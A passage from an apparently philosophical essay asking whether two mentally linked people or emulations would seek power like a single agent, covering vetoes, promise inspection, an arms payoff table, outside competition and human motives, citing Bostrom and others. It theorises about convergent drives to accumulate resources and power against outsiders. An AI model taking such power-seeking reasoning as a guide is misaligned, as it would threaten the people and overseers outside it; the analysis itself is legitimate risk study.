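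Some of this could work for the economist and the physicist if they were emulations, but two living people could not return their inspectors to yesterday's state. No one knows how to find a promise in a brain, either. A person's intention to pay may be spread over memories, habits and feelings about the other person, and she may be wrong about what she will do. The project would also give her nearly three times as many units as him, perhaps enough to disable whatever is meant to enforce the promise.

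Inspecting each other's minds also carries risks. A link that let one person read another's intentions might also let them change those intentions, or learn the lowest offer the other would accept in their next negotiation. Each might want to read the other's mind while keeping their own private.

### Do vetoes hold a coalition back?

A coalition might be less dangerous to outsiders than a single agent, because its members could veto each other's grabs for power. The 50/50 example supports this when promises are weak, and the effect could be much larger in a bigger network. If each of ten members independently had an even chance of gaining from a project, all ten would gain from only about one project in a thousand.

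But the restraint comes from a failure to share the gains, so anything that makes the members' promises to each other more reliable also removes some of the restraint. A good link could therefore make a coalition pursue resources as effectively as a single agent, even if its members never share a goal.

Members of a linked group are also unusually unlikely to veto convergent drives. The economist would block publication and the physicist would block secret trading, but both might agree to buy more computers, because computers would help with either plan. A coalition might well find it easier to agree on getting richer than on how to spend the money, and it might keep accumulating resources partly for that reason.

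Vetoes protect whatever is already happening, even if it is harmful. If the pair had set up a fund that automatically bought computing power, and both had to agree to stop it, the member who gained more from the fund could keep it running.

Distrust between members also gives them a reason to seek power that does not apply to a single agent. Suppose each member starts with 50 units and can spend 10 on weapons, and an armed member can take 20 units from an unarmed one. In each cell, the economist's result comes first.

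| | Physicist arms | Physicist doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Economist arms | 40, 40 | 60, 30 |
| Economist doesn't | 30, 60 | 50, 50 |

The economist and the physicist each end up with 10 more units by arming, whatever the other does. So they both arm, and are left with 80 units between them instead of 100. A single agent would not waste 20 units defending itself from itself. Both members might then look outside the network to make up their losses. If they could inspect each other for weapons, they could avoid the waste, but they would also have 20 more units to use against outsiders.

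Tarsney suggests that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. He contrasts this with friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. Two linked people who deferred to each other this much would have no reason to arm against one another, even if they remained separate agents.

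### What outside rivals change

Outside competition can remove a veto without any promise. Suppose a rival network will take some of the pair's customers if they turn down the project, leaving each of them with 30 units. The economist now prefers the 40 units he would get from the project, so he accepts it even if the physicist gives him nothing. An observer who saw only this choice might think the pair had merged.

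Shulman expects severe competition among emulations. A group that fell behind might no longer be able to pay for the computers its members ran on, so groups would be under pressure to try changes to their own software that raised productivity, even ones that risked insanity or altered their values. Under that much pressure, a coalition and a single agent might make very similar choices, at least until the danger passed.

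Competition can also make seeking power less attractive. Tarsney argues that a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents. But nobody has such a chance in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is very risky and rules out other things an agent may want. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken the resources within reach, and he admits that nobody fully understands how rivals affect his argument.

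Countries offer a partial comparison. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Countries have also built armies despite many internal vetoes, which is a reason to doubt that a coalition would be harmless just because its members disagreed. However, countries have never had links that let their citizens read each other's intentions.

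Vetoes would probably restrain a linked coalition most when its members were content with their situation, when a project's gains went mainly to a few of them, and when they could not rely on each other's promises. Vetoes would restrain a coalition much less if it faced a common threat. A single agent would have no internal vetoes to restrain it, but it would also lack the fear that makes coalition members arm against each other.

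### Human members

The theorems concern agents whose goals we don't know, but we would know a great deal about the economist and the physicist. Bostrom treats convergent drives as only one way to predict what an artificial mind will do. Another is to look at where it came from. An emulation, for example, may inherit the motives of the person it copies, although Bostrom warns that copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

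Human motives would make some of the drives stronger. Most people value living for its own sake, not just as a way to finish a project, so both members might still want to survive after their work was done. People also seek wealth for status, as Bostrom observes, and status depends on comparison with others. If the economist minded having less than the physicist, he might reject even a project that left him with 70 units and her with 80.

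Other drives would be weaker. People let their values change all the time, and sometimes choose to change them. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it. People also often decide they have enough. The physicist might turn down the project because she would rather have a quiet life, and, as Thorstad says, most people do not find ruling the world very appealing.

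Affection could also partly replace inspection. If the physicist had come to like the economist, or was used to keeping her word, she might hand over the 30 units without anyone checking her mind. Resentment could lead one of them to wreck a deal that would have made both richer.

Merging would not necessarily remove these attachments. Parfit guessed that when two people fuse, their compatible desires survive. The economist's love for his children does not conflict with anything the physicist wants, so the merged person would probably still love them. If the physicist had elderly parents to support, the merged person would have both families to provide for, and so would have more use for money than either the economist or the physicist did.
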